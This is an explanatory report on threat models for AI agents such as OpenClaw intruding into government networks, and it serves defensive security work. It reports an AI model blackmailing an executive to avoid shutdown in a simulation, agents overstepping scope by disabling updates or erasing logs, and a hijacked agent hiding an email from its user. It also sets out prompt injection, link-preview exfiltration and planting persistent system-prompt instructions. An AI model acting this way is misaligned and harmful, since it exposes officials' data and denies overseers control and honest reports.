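# AI agents as a route into government systems: threat models for operating-system-level intrusion, and how states respond

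## AI agents, computer privileges and the government systems at stake

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read files, run commands, browse the web and send messages. A person who installs one on a work computer gives it much of their own access to that computer and to the mail, documents and online accounts they reach through it. If a government official uses an agent, anyone who gains influence over it may gain the official's access. An intruder can also use their own agent to attack a ministry from outside.

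Much of the public argument concerns OpenClaw, an open-source agent by the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger that first appeared in November 2025 under another name. It runs on the user's computer with broad access to the machine, and users instruct it through messaging apps. In March 2026 Chinese authorities told state agencies and state-owned firms to keep it off office devices or seek approval first, according to The Online Citizen's *China restricts OpenClaw AI on government devices amid security concerns*.

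### How an agent acts on a computer

A language model on its own only produces text. A second program, the runtime, turns it into an agent by treating some of that text as requests for action. The runtime sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools. The model replies in a fixed format that names a tool and gives the details of the call. The runtime carries out the call, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. This repeats until the model's output marks the task as complete or the runtime reaches a limit on the number of steps.

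*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) traces an agent's operating cycle through a harmless request to put next week's weather forecast in a spreadsheet. A chatbot without tools could at best type out a table for the user to copy, and it would have no forecast to put in it. The agent's runtime first gathers context, such as the user's location from a memory file and the descriptions of a weather service and a spreadsheet tool. The model requests the forecast, and the runtime fetches it and returns the figures as text. The model then requests a new file containing those figures, and the runtime saves it to the disk.

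File access let the agent save the spreadsheet, and in many set-ups it also lets the agent open every other document in the folder. Command execution lets an agent do more. If the computer has no spreadsheet software, the agent can download and install it, write a short script and schedule that script for every Monday morning. Users want an agent to do this, but the same tool can also run commands unrelated to their task. According to OpenClaw's *Exec tool*, the manual page for this ability, switching off the agent's file-writing tools does not make the command tool read-only, because a command can still create, edit or delete files.

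An incoming message or a scheduled job can also start the cycle, as Pirch and colleagues describe, so an agent that watches an inbox may begin work on a stranger's email with no one at the keyboard.

### Accounts, privileges and inherited access

An operating system such as Windows, macOS or Linux decides what a program may do largely by checking which user is running it. Each user has an account with privileges, which determine what that person can read, change or run. An administrator account, called root on Linux and similar systems, can read other people's files and alter the system itself, for instance by switching off protections. A running program is called a process. The command shell is a program that accepts typed commands and starts other processes in response, and an agent's command tool usually works through it.

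On Windows, programs inherit a user's access through an access token. Microsoft's *Access tokens* explains that the system creates this record of the user's identity, groups and privileges when the user logs on with a correct password, and that every process run for that user carries a copy. According to Microsoft's *What Are Access Tokens?*, the system checks the token whenever a process tries to open a protected file or perform a privileged task. A word processor and an agent started by the same official normally carry the same privileges, so the check normally gives the same result for both. The result does not depend on who wrote the text that led to the request.

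Withholding administrator rights from an AI agent gives partial protection, because an ordinary account usually cannot disable security software or open a colleague's private files. But an official's ordinary account still gives access to the official's drafts, mailbox, calendar and shared drives, which are what a spy most wants.

An agent can reach systems beyond the computer through stored credentials, which are the passwords, keys and login tokens that programs keep so that the user need not log in every time. OpenClaw's security documentation says that the program stores a WhatsApp login and the keys for the language model in files under the user's home folder, near transcripts of past sessions that any program with access to those files can read. Someone who copies a login token can use a mail or cloud service through its normal interfaces. Microsoft's *Running OpenClaw safely* (2026)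 warns that this activity often resembles legitimate automation. Cleaning the computer afterwards does not cancel a copied key.

An agent normally inherits its user's privileges, but there are ways to avoid this. On Android and iOS, an app must declare the permissions it wants, and the user must grant them. On a desktop, an organisation can apply the principle of least privilege (giving a user or program only the access its task needs) by running the agent under a separate account with few privileges. It can also use a sandbox, an environment that confines a program to a limited set of files, commands and connections. Pirch and colleagues examined four agents of this type and found that one, Nvidia's NemoClaw, starts the whole agent inside a sandbox.

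By default, OpenClaw's sandbox is off and the program runs commands on the computer without asking for approval. The OpenClaw developers defend the missing approval step as a deliberate choice for a personal assistant with one trusted user. That seems reasonable for a hobbyist at home, but it suits an official badly, because the ministry bears the loss from a risk the official accepted. Microsoft advises organisations to treat the program as untrusted code with lasting credentials and to keep it off standard workstations. China's National Computer Network Emergency Response Technical Team reached much the same technical judgement, calling the default configuration "extremely fragile", according to China Daily.

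A user might try to make up for loose settings by adding a rule to the agent's instructions, such as "never open the personnel folder". Pirch and colleagues point out that such rules only guide the model and that later text can override them. If the operating system denies the agent access to the folder, the agent cannot open it, whatever the model writes.

### How an outsider can steer an agent

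In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate with no access to the recruiter's computer adds invisible text to a CV, telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. This can work because the model receives the recruiter's request and the CV as one sequence of tokens, the fragments of text that it processes, and nothing in its design separates instructions from data. In SQL injection, an older attack, a visitor types database commands into a web form, and programmers can prevent this by fixing in advance which part of a query is data. David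 C doubts that language models will ever have an equally complete fix. Restricting who may message the agent does not remove the problem, since the hostile text can arrive in a web page or attachment that the user asked it to read. All four agents that Pirch and colleagues studied put trusted and untrusted text into the same context.

A confused deputy is a trusted program that someone with less access tricks into using its own access for them. The idea predates language models but fits agents closely. The Australian Signals Directorate, in guidance written with its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts, describes a hypothetical agent that installs security updates and can therefore write to almost any file. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent's permissions allow both, so it does both and erases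 the record of the network's traffic. In another of the agencies' hypothetical scenarios, an attacker takes over a minor tool that a procurement agent relies on, then uses the agent's privileges to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent made the changes. Neither attack requires unusual techniques, and prompt injection is one way to trick an agent. A programmer can repair an ordinary confused deputy by making it check the rights of whoever is asking, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and argues that designers can only reduce the risk and limit the damage.

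Whether a successful injection leads to stolen documents depends on what else the agent can do. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three conditions that are dangerous together: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate with the outside. An attacker can place instructions in the untrusted content that tell the agent to collect private data and send it out. If any of the three conditions is missing, this particular theft fails. The outgoing channel can be hard to notice, since a request to load an image from the attacker's website can carry stolen text in its address.

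A single tool may supply all three conditions. Willison gives the example of a connector for GitHub, a site where programmers store code, that let an agent read public comments anyone could post, open private projects, and publish proposed changes that outsiders could see. He also lists more than a dozen commercial products, including ChatGPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot, in which researchers had demonstrated attacks of this kind. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the outgoing channel, which left the model as easy to fool as before. An official's ordinary work also meets all three conditions, since it involves confidential drafts on the disk, letters from the public in the inbox, and a mail program that can write to anyone.

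The trifecta covers theft but not sabotage. If an agent can run commands and has sufficient privileges, hostile text can cause it to delete an archive or alter a figure in a briefing, even without an outgoing channel.

### Four kinds of government system

Government systems differ widely in how exposed they are, and an assessment that treats them alike will overstate some dangers and miss others. Arrangements vary between countries, and governments publish little about the more sensitive ones, but four kinds of system are common enough to describe separately.

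Public websites are on the internet by design. Many hold only published information, so defacing one mostly causes embarrassment. Others take tax returns or benefit claims, and the databases behind those sites matter far more than the pages.

Ministries do their unclassified work on office networks, which include email, shared drives and staff computers. These networks normally connect to the internet, through firewalls and filters, because officials must correspond with people outside. They often hold sensitive unclassified material, such as negotiating positions, personnel files and draft budgets. Officials are also more likely to install an agent here than on other government systems, with or without permission.

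Ministers, heads of government and the people who run their offices use phones, tablets and laptops, most of which connect to the internet, often over mobile or hotel networks that the government does not control. A leader's phone can expose messages, movements and, through its microphone, conversations. An aide's laptop may be nearly as valuable to an intruder, because so much of the leader's diary and paperwork passes through it, and the aide is probably more likely than the leader to try a new AI assistant. There is no public record of an AI agent reaching a leader's own systems, so the concern is inferred from what agents can do and what these devices contain.

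Classified networks carry secret material and are normally separated from the public internet by an air gap, meaning they have no network connection to the outside. An agent behind an air gap cannot fetch a hostile web page or post a document to an attacker's server, which removes the easiest form of Willison's third condition. Outside material still gets in because staff have to bring in software updates, documents and, increasingly, AI models.

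### Four routes into them

A hijacked agent is a legitimately installed agent that an outsider has manipulated into acting for them, typically by prompt injection. Because the agent already has access to the organisation's systems, the outsider does not need to crack a password or plant malware. Office networks and staff devices are the natural targets.

A corrupted supplier compromises the product before it reaches the organisation. The supplier may be the company that makes the agent, the maker of the model inside it, or the author of a skill, an add-on of instructions or code that gives an agent a new ability. Microsoft likens installing an OpenClaw skill to installing privileged code. Of the four routes, this is the most obvious way across an air gap, because the organisation itself brings the product inside.

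An intruder runs an attacker-operated agent on their own computers to find weaknesses in government systems and break in. The government need not use AI at all to be attacked this way, so a ministry cannot prevent it by forbidding staff to install agents. The agent starts with no access. It has to gain some, for example through an exposed website or a stolen password, before it can attempt lateral movement, which means going from one compromised computer or account to others on the same network.

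An out-of-scope agent enters a system or takes an action without being asked to, and there may be no attacker directing it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give a mild example, in which an agent told to keep a server running as much as possible disables security updates because they cause restarts. The more serious case, in which an agent breaks into someone else's system while carrying out its own task, was hypothetical until 2026.

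Real cases can combine routes. An attacker may publish a skill whose only harmful content is a paragraph of hidden instructions, which combines a corrupted supplier with prompt injection. An attacker-operated agent that gets into a ministry may also find a legitimate agent there to hijack.

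## Drawing up a threat model for a government network

A threat model sets out in writing what an organisation must protect, from whom, by which routes they could reach it, and what stands in the way. The Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies recommend drawing one up when planning to deploy an agent, in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, their joint guidance of 1 May 2026. They name lists of risks to consult and leave the procedure to general security practice, where it usually runs in this order:

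1. List the assets, meaning the information, accounts and functions whose loss or corruption would matter.
2. Draw how data moves between people, programs and systems, and mark each trust boundary, a point where data or commands pass from a less trusted part of a system to a more trusted one.
3. Name the adversaries and what each of them is able to do.
4. Trace the routes from each adversary to each asset, noting what could stop them on the way.
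5. Rate each route for likelihood and damage.
6. Record the assumptions behind the ratings.

### An aide's agent in a private office

In a hypothetical case, an aide in a minister's private office, the small team that runs the minister's diary, correspondence and papers, installs an agent on a work laptop and connects it to mail, calendar and the office's shared files. Each morning the agent sorts the overnight mail, drafts replies, fixes diary clashes and puts together a folder of briefing papers. It runs under the aide's account, without administrator rights, and can read and send mail. The model runs on the vendor's servers. The six agencies advise keeping agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, so this use falls outside their advice, but an assessor may well find such an agent already in use.

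The obvious assets are draft decisions, negotiating positions and the diary, which shows where the minister will be and when. The aide's authority is easier to overlook, but the ability to send email from the private office also needs protecting, because other officials act on those emails without checking with the minister. The agent also creates a new asset. The agencies point out that agents collect prompts, organisational documents and access keys in one place, which makes them attractive targets. In this office, the agent's memory may summarise the minister's week better than any document on the shared drive.

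Before the agent was installed, a data-flow diagram would have shown mail passing through a filter at a trust boundary, then sitting in the inbox until a person read it. Now the inbox feeds a program that can act, so there is another boundary between the inbox and the agent. Calendar invitations, web pages and documents that other departments have edited also cross it. The agent sends text from whatever it reads to the vendor's servers, which the aide may never have thought of as sending papers outside the ministry.

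The threat model diagram needs a separate box for the agent's memory. MITRE (2026), an American non-profit research organisation, investigated OpenClaw in February and found that it stored web pages, user commands and the output of third-party skills identically, with no trust levels and no expiry. A sentence from a stranger's email could stay in the memory for days, with nothing to distinguish it from something the aide had typed.

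### Three ways to model the agent

The threat model also needs to describe the agent. An assessor can treat it as software with flaws, as an insider with authorised access, or as an operating system in its own right, and this choice affects which attack routes the assessor thinks of.

If a ministry treats the agent as software with flaws, it can manage the risk with what it already has: an inventory of products, a list of known vulnerabilities, and someone responsible for installing fixes. The six agencies want AI security handled within established frameworks largely because AI systems run on ordinary software, hardware and networks. Pirch and colleagues report that OpenClaw accumulated over 100 CVEs (entries in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities) within months of its release, five of them critical and 41 of high severity. A patch can fix a flaw like the one MITRE examined, which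 could give an attacker control of the computer after one click on a crafted link.

Patching does not protect against a hostile email that the agent reads exactly as its designers intended. Pirch and colleagues conclude that some agent capabilities remain insecure by design. MITRE likewise warns that the most dangerous exploits may go beyond low-level bugs to "high-level abuses of trust, configuration, and autonomy". A team that counts only unpatched flaws would wrongly judge a fully updated agent in the private office to be safe.

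The insider view starts from what the agent is permitted to do when the system is working normally. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) uses the American government's definition of insider threat, in which someone with authorised access harms national security "wittingly or unwittingly". The definition does not require malice, so it covers a careless clerk, and it would cover an agent that follows a hidden instruction if it extended to software. Most American insider-risk rules refer to a person or to personnel, so an agent with an aide's access may not be subject to the vetting and monitoring that the aide undergoes.

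The comparison between AI agents and human insiders is much weaker on motive. Graves (2026) observes in *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial* that AI models do not betray anyone for money, ideology, coercion or ego. Much of the vetting of people depends on those motives. Financial investigation helped to expose Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who lived far beyond his visible means, but an AI agent has no bank account to examine, no fear of prison and no loyalty for an adversary to overcome. A foreign intelligence service that might spend years recruiting an aide might take control of the aide's agent in seconds with a paragraph of hidden text, and the same text might work on other copies of the product.

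The comparison is stronger when it concerns the agent's position. Graves would apply counterintelligence methods only to a system that has trusted access, some delegated discretion and enough influence to shape what the institution believes, and whose workings are hard to inspect. She treats an ordinary wrong answer as an accuracy problem and a software vulnerability as a cybersecurity problem. The private-office agent meets her threshold because it selects which overnight messages reach the minister's folder. Her closest human parallel is Kim Philby, the senior British intelligence officer who spied for the Soviet Union and could influence how his own service understood its main target. An outsider who influenced the agent's choice of papers would gain a little of that kind of influence without stealing anything. The minister's picture of events therefore belongs on the list of assets, though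 a team thinking only about theft would probably omit it.

An agent in this position could also do harm with no outsider involved. Graves recounts a simulation from June 2025 in which the AI company Anthropic gave its model Claude control of a fictional firm's email. Claude wrote a message threatening to reveal an executive's affair unless he cancelled its shutdown. Most of the 16 models Anthropic tested in similar set-ups showed some tendency to blackmail. By May 2026 the company was reporting a blackmail rate near zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Pistillo and colleagues caution that behaviour in contrived tests may not carry over to deployment. These simulations are a reason to include the possibility in a threat model, but they can't be used to estimate how likely it is.

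A model is easier to inspect than a person. Graves notes that developers can study a model's training data and internal activity, test it at scale, pause it and copy it. A ministry that only rents the model has less of this advantage, because the vendor holds the training data and controls access to the internal activity. Pistillo and colleagues call the insider risk from AI "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from human insiders. The comparison seems to hold for the damage that access makes possible, but not for how to prevent it.

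Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, treat the modern agent as an operating system because it shares the computer's resources among several tasks, controls access to them through its tools, and keeps information between sessions. They searched agents for counterparts to 116 mechanisms from standard operating-system textbooks. Only 11 had a counterpart that behaved essentially the same way. Another 65 were missing, and most of these were protections, such as limits on resource use or an audit record that the audited program cannot alter.

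Ring 0 is the processor's most privileged level, where the core of an operating system runs. Ordinary programs run at a lower level. The title uses the term figuratively, since an agent has only its user's authority over the computer. Its point is that agents have no such division inside them, so a request from the aide and an attachment from a stranger can both lead to actions with the aide's full authority.

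Li and colleagues tested part of this map on three coding agents: Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. When an agent's file tool refused to write to a location, the same write succeeded through the command shell. When resuming a saved session, all three agents loaded a forged entry as though the user had typed it. For the private office, this means a rule attached to one tool protects little if another tool can reach the same file. It also means the agent's transcript is poor evidence of what the agent did.

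This approach is little help in estimating likelihood. Li and colleagues treat the model as the processor, leave its properties out of scope, and report no attack success rates. They reached 84 of their 116 verdicts by analysing documentation and design, without an experiment or a cited measurement. Pirch and colleagues instead treat the model as an untrusted user and the runtime as the kernel, the core of an operating system that decides what users may do. Their version makes boundaries easier to draw because it shows that the check on an action belongs outside the model, a rule that Li and colleagues also reach. The analogy works with either arrangement, which suggests using it as a checklist of protections to look for rather than as a definition of an agent.

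### Adversaries and the lists of risks

The most capable adversary of a minister's private office is a foreign intelligence service, which can wait for months, pressure a supplier and combine several routes of attack. Criminals may want credentials to sell, and a colleague with less access may want to see papers above their grade. Prompt injection adds a far larger group, because anyone who can put text in front of the agent can try to attack it, and the office has to accept letters from the public. The threat model should also cover an agent that exceeds its authority while doing its job, with no adversary involved.

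AI now adds to what human adversaries can do. Anthropic used ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attackers' methods, to analyse accounts that its safeguards and investigators had flagged in a period ending in March 2026. It observed 13,873 actions across 482 techniques and all 14 of the catalogue's tactics, which are the aims an attacker pursues at different points in an intrusion. So an assessor should not assume that AI helps only with writing phishing emails. Because the count covers only accounts that one company caught on its own service, it does not show how common such attackers are.

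Lists of known risks help an assessor notice routes that the drawing alone does not suggest. The six agencies sort agent risks into five classes. One class is privilege risks, which arise when an agent has more access than its task needs or when someone steals its identity. The agencies illustrate privilege risks with their procurement agent.

Design and configuration risks come from how an organisation sets up an agent. The agencies imagine an agent that sorts customer-support tickets and checks its permissions only at start-up. An attacker compromises a scheduling component, and the agent keeps relying on its old approvals, which exposes sensitive account functions. Because the agent is poorly isolated from the others, the attacker then moves on to those that handle billing and refunds.

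Behaviour risks arise when an agent pursues its goal in an unintended way, acts deceptively or follows a malicious prompt. Structural risks come from the connections between agents, tools and outside services. In the agencies' scenario, a small flaw makes several agents pass vague subtasks back and forth until resources run short. One agent then selects a malicious tool, and the tool's instructions spread because the agents trust one another's messages. Accountability risks arise when nobody can reconstruct a decision. For example, several agents each handle one stage of a payment that turns out to be wrong, and nobody can tell from the scattered logs which agent or design choice caused the error.

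The agencies point to two outside lists, which classify threats differently. OWASP, a software-security community, developed its list of ten risks for agents with more than 100 experts and practitioners (OWASP, 2025). *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) links most of these risks to a known incident or attack. ATLAS is MITRE's catalogue of adversaries' techniques against AI systems. The table approximately matches the five classes with the OWASP entries and with the techniques that MITRE applied to OpenClaw.

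| Class in the joint guidance | Nearest OWASP entries | Nearest ATLAS techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | Identity and privilege abuse | Taking credentials from the agent's tools or configuration |
| Design and configuration | Unexpected code execution | Changing the agent's configuration; escaping from its confined environment |
| Behaviour | Goal hijack; tool misuse; memory and context poisoning; rogue agents | Prompt injection; context poisoning; destroying data through the agent's tools |
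| Structure | Supply chain vulnerabilities; insecure communication between agents; cascading failures | Compromise of the AI supply chain |
| Accountability | Exploitation of human trust in agents, in part | No technique; logging appears as a defence |

ATLAS is best for tracing a route because it follows what an adversary does from entry to damage, so it has no natural place for an agent that oversteps with no adversary involved. OWASP covers that case under "rogue agents", by which Sotiropoulos and colleagues mean misalignment, concealment and self-directed action. The six agencies use the same phrase for compromised agents that mislead others in a group, and class this as a structural risk. Two departments could easily agree that rogue agents are a priority but mean different things by the term.

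The agencies' own classes overlap too. Their example of a behaviour risk is the agent that deletes firewall logs at an unprivileged employee's request, but the harm depends on the agent having too much access, which is how they define a privilege risk. The classes are therefore safer to use for finding gaps than for counting risks. Accountability is the agencies' most useful addition for a government, which may have to explain a decision to a court or a parliament long after the agent made it.

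### Where each route ends

In the private office, an attacker's shortest route is to hijack the aide's agent. A member of the public sends an email with hidden instructions, and the agent reads it during the morning sort and sends papers out in a message. The attacker can reach whatever the aide's accounts can open, but not the minister's phone, because the agent has no privileges there. Reaching the phone would take a further step, such as using the aide's real account to send the minister a link they are likely to trust.

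A corrupted supplier could reach the same accounts, and every other office that uses the product, at the same time through an update to a skill or to the agent itself. An intruder with an attacker-operated agent would first have to get into the network and then move across it to the aide's laptop. The keys that the aide's agent stores there would make the laptop a more valuable target than before. An out-of-scope agent, asked by the aide to resolve a diary clash, might share the minister's whole calendar with a conference organiser.

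Other government systems put different obstacles in the way. The table gives the likely end of each route.

| Route | Public websites | Office networks | Leaders' and aides' devices | Classified networks behind an air gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacked agent | Ends at the pages or databases that an agent on the site can use | Ends at the user's mail, files and online accounts | Ends at the accounts of whoever runs the agent; a leader's own device takes a further step | Hostile text must arrive in imported material; sabotage is possible, but stolen data has no network path out |
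| Corrupted supplier | Ends at the server and the data it can read | Ends at every computer that runs the product | Ends at any device with the agent or skill installed | Can cross inside an approved product; the supplier cannot steer it over the internet |
| Attacker-operated agent | Can attack directly from the internet | Needs an exposed service or stolen password, then lateral movement | Needs a stolen account, a malicious link or a flaw in the device | Stops at the gap unless a person or a storage device carries something across |
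| Out-of-scope agent | Ends where its permissions, or a weakness it finds, run out | Ends at the limit of the access it has or can find | Ends at the accounts and data that the device opens | An agent outside stops at the gap; one installed inside can overstep there |

An air gap prevents remote control and makes stolen files harder to remove, but it does not keep out what staff bring in on purpose. Pistillo and colleagues report that the American military now has AI models on its Impact Level 6 and 7 networks, its designations for classified environments. An agent there could still delete records, or show them to someone who has a clearance but no need to see them. The GenAI.mil platform has reached 1.3 million users, who may build agents that work with the military's most sensitive unclassified data. An assessor in that organisation has to assume that agents already run on office networks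 and will soon run on classified ones, if they don't already.

An intruder can also reach a leader's secrets through other people, without first breaking into anything the leader owns. Aides are the most direct route, since an aide who manages the diary and inbox may have delegated access to both, and anyone who hijacked the aide's agent would gain the same access. A spouse's or child's agent with access to a family calendar, a shared photo album or a home computer could reveal travel plans and private contacts, and the government has no authority over those devices. Contractors range from event organisers, who know a little, to the company that manages the ministry's phones and laptops. That company may be able to install software on the leader's device remotely, so an intruder in its systems could do the same. The threat model should include each of these people by role, with what they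 can see and change, even where the ministry can only offer them advice.

These routes to a leader are inferred from access, and no public case supports them. The closest entry in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue is an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure, added in October (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026). It supports the attacker-operated route into government systems in general, but "AI-assisted" doesn't specify how much of the work an agent did. The lack of a public case involving a leader is weak reassurance, because governments have good reasons to keep such a breach secret and investigators may be unable to tell an agent's actions from its user's.

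### Ratings and assumptions

There is little evidence about likelihood, so a threat model should give the reasons for its ratings. ATLAS is a starting point because it labels each technique by maturity, a scheme introduced in MITRE's *Updates* (2025). The lowest level, "feasible", means the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. The next is "demonstrated", followed by "realized", which means the technique has been used in the wild. In its OpenClaw investigation, MITRE rated compromise of the AI supply chain and theft through an agent's tools as realized, and prompt injection, memory poisoning and credential harvesting as demonstrated.

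MITRE uses these labels as a proxy for real-world likelihood, which is reasonable for ranking techniques but risky for more precise estimates. The labels show that a technique has worked somewhere, but not how often it works or whether anyone has tried it on a ministry. All four of the OpenClaw cases that MITRE examined came from security researchers who found weaknesses or demonstrated attacks. A label can also be out of date, so "demonstrated" is not a good reason to delay defending against a technique.

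The hijacked agent deserves the highest combined rating for the private office. The attack needs only an email, the agent can read secrets and send messages, and the loss of a negotiating position could be permanent. A corrupted supplier seems less likely on any given day but would affect many offices at once, so its rating should count the harm across the whole government. The attacker-operated route existed before the aide installed anything, so its rating should reflect how much worse the stored keys make it. Small oversteps by the agent, like the shared calendar, are probably more likely than a break-in and would usually do less damage. Multiplying scores from one to five would rank these threats neatly but hide that the likelihoods are guesses of very different quality.

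Each rating depends on assumptions that somebody should write down and be responsible for. Here the assessor has assumed that the aide has no administrator rights, that the mail filter lets hidden text through, that the minister runs no agent, and that nobody has connected the agent to further accounts. The last assumption could become false in an afternoon. The procurement agent in the joint guidance became dangerous partly because its owners reviewed its permissions only once, at deployment. A threat model can likewise become outdated if nobody reviews it after it is written.

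A new agent skill, a change of AI model, a new connection or a new kind of attack is reason enough to redo the threat model. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that one phase of work with industry helped update and expand the ATLAS catalogue with more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques, and that ATLAS has moved to monthly releases. An annual review would therefore miss most of a year's additions.

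## Hijacking an agent that already works inside

An outsider who wants to hijack the aide's agent in the minister's private office first has to get hostile text to the agent, and the agent has to treat it as an instruction. The agent then has to use the aide's access to do something harmful. After that, papers leave the office or the attacker gains a lasting foothold. To reach anything the aide can't open, the attacker has to move to other accounts. A defender can stop the attack at any step, but the early steps are hard to block because the aide installed the agent to read mail and act on it.

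### How hostile text becomes an instruction

The attacker needs a channel that the agent reads. In the private office, this could be an email to the public address, a calendar invitation, an attachment, or a web page that the agent opens while preparing a briefing. A mail filter that looks for malware and known bad senders may miss a polite letter with one paragraph of instructions for the agent. The office could let the agent read only mail from other departments, but this would make the agent much less useful and wouldn't protect it if one of those departments passed on malicious instructions.

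The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) describes a case from December in which a developer using the Chinese cloud provider's official command-line tool received error messages containing 7,153 bytes of text addressed to his AI agent. The text asked for the computer's login name and the agent's model, task, instructions and available tools. Alibaba Cloud called this a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse and promised to stop returning such prompts. The developer supplied nothing, and there is no evidence that any agent complied. His connection had a valid certificate, which shows that the text came from the provider but not that an agent should obey it. An attacker who obtained the same list of tools and instructions could use it to prepare a better injection.

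Next, the attacker needs wording that the model will act on. The model receives the aide's request and the stranger's email as one sequence of tokens. To help it distinguish them, the runtime puts markers around each part, and developers train the model to give the user's words more weight. But the markers are also tokens, and the weighting is a tendency learned from examples, so the weighting can fail on text unlike those examples. Pirch and colleagues conclude that such defences are not a robust boundary.

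The aide will want the agent to act on some of the requests it reads, which also makes malicious requests harder to distinguish. If another department asks for the revised draft by noon, a useful agent finds the draft and prepares a reply. Whether the agent should follow a request therefore depends on who wrote it and what the aide would want, and the model has to infer both from text that an attacker can imitate. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a forged email thread in which the user seems to have approved the release of confidential data. The agent reads the thread, infers consent and sends the data out. In another attack from the paper, a calendar note, a document and an email each contain a harmless-looking task, but together the tasks lead the agent to pay the attacker.

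Other attackers imitate the software that controls the model. MITRE describes a demonstration in which researchers at the security company HiddenLayer made a web page that copied the markers OpenClaw uses to control its model. The model then called the command tool without the user's approval. Zico Kolter, co-founder of the AI security company Gray Swan, warns that attackers now use long, code-like passages that models mistake for genuine instructions, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

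Developers can train the model to resist such text and add safeguards around it. Anthropic tested its browser agent against an adaptive attacker with 100 attempts in each environment. Attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 alone and 1.4% with improved safeguards. MITRE also recommends restricting which tools an agent may call while handling untrusted data. This restriction works even if the model fails to recognise the attack. In the private office, however, nearly all incoming mail is untrusted, so a strict version would stop the agent from doing much of its job.

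### What the agent does in the aide's name

The attacker also needs the agent to have useful access, but doesn't need to know where the papers are. A human intruder would have to learn how the office organises its shared drive, whereas an agent can search the drive by subject. Narrower permissions would limit what the search finds. The office could also require a person to approve any message, deletion or use of a password, as MITRE recommends. Approval helps only if the aide can see what the agent is about to do and takes the time to check. Pirch and colleagues warn of approval fatigue, in which users who see too many requests begin to accept them all.

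The resulting actions look legitimate in the logs because the agent uses the aide's account, laptop and usual programs. A file server's log can show which account opened a document and when, but not that a sentence in a stranger's email prompted the agent to open it. In October 2026, Najyb Al Maskari, who directs government cybersecurity operations at Abu Dhabi's Department of Government Enablement, called this the biggest danger from agents. A manipulated agent will carry out an attacker's tasks "as if they were authorised", he told Khaleej Times (*AI agents could be tricked into accessing sensitive UAE government data*, 2026). His department was then extending AI security protections to more than 50 government entities.

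The agent's own record of tool calls could reveal more, but few users read it. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that these records are too long and complex for people to inspect properly. An attack can therefore stay hidden as long as the agent's final reply looks normal. In one of their tests, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A fake marketing email tells the agent to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The agent does so and presents an ordinary-looking list. The same attack on the private office would steal no files and make no unusual connection, so the aide would have to notice that a message was missing.

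### How papers leave and intruders stay

An attacker could have the agent email documents out, but there are less visible channels. In February 2026, researchers at the security company PromptArmor showed how a manipulated OpenClaw agent could put confidential data into a web link in its reply to the user. As The Hacker News explains in its account of a Chinese government warning about OpenClaw, apps such as Telegram and Discord automatically fetch a preview of any link in a message, so the data reaches the attacker's website before anyone clicks. Turning off link previews would prevent this, but restricting the agent's own web access may not, because the messaging app makes the request.

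An attacker who wants to keep access to an agent must get it to save something. In HiddenLayer's demonstration, the web page caused the agent to run a script that planted instructions in its future system prompts, the standing instructions the model receives at the start of a session. The attacker could then send new orders from a remote server. Deleting the web page or the original email would not end the intrusion. MITRE recommends protecting the agent's memory and separating the component that reads untrusted text from the one that acts. In February 2026, it still listed mitigations as under investigation for two related techniques, changing the agent's configuration and escaping from its container.

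To move to other accounts, the attacker needs credentials or someone's trust. Keys stored on the aide's laptop may give access to other services. The hijacked agent can also email colleagues from the private office, and those emails could carry hidden instructions for the colleagues' agents. Dziemian and colleagues cite earlier research on injections that spread themselves across networks of agents in this way. A ministry could slow this by issuing credentials that expire quickly and confirming unusual requests over the phone.

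If several officials share one agent, the attacker may not need another account. In all four agent programs that Pirch and colleagues tested, one user could extract data from another user's session. An attacker who gained a junior official's access to a shared agent could then read what an aide had discussed with it.

### Control interfaces open to the internet

An attacker does not need to send a hostile email if the agent's control interface is reachable from the internet. MITRE reports that in January 2026 a security researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw interfaces exposed this way. The researcher could read the agents' configuration files, which held credentials for connected applications, and also obtained root access inside an agent's container by typing requests into the chat window. The model's resistance to prompt injection does not prevent this, because the attacker gives orders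 through the owner's channel.

Counts of reachable OpenClaw installations rose quickly. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* reported more than 21,000 on 31 January 2026. The security company SecurityScorecard found 40,214 soon afterwards (Infosecurity Magazine, *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*). The figure had passed 135,000 by 12 February (Constantinescu, 2026, *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk*). A month later, a centre under China's Ministry of Public Security counted more than 200,000 worldwide and about 23,000 in China (Zhao, 2026, *China's cybersecurity agency issues warning on AI agent OpenClaw*).

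These organisations may have counted differently, so the figures are a poor measure of growth. They also cover installations belonging to every kind of owner, and an installation that responds to a scan may still reject commands from strangers. SecurityScorecard judged that 63% of the deployments it observed were vulnerable. It linked 549 exposed installations to earlier breach activity, but this doesn't establish that the agent caused any of the breaches.

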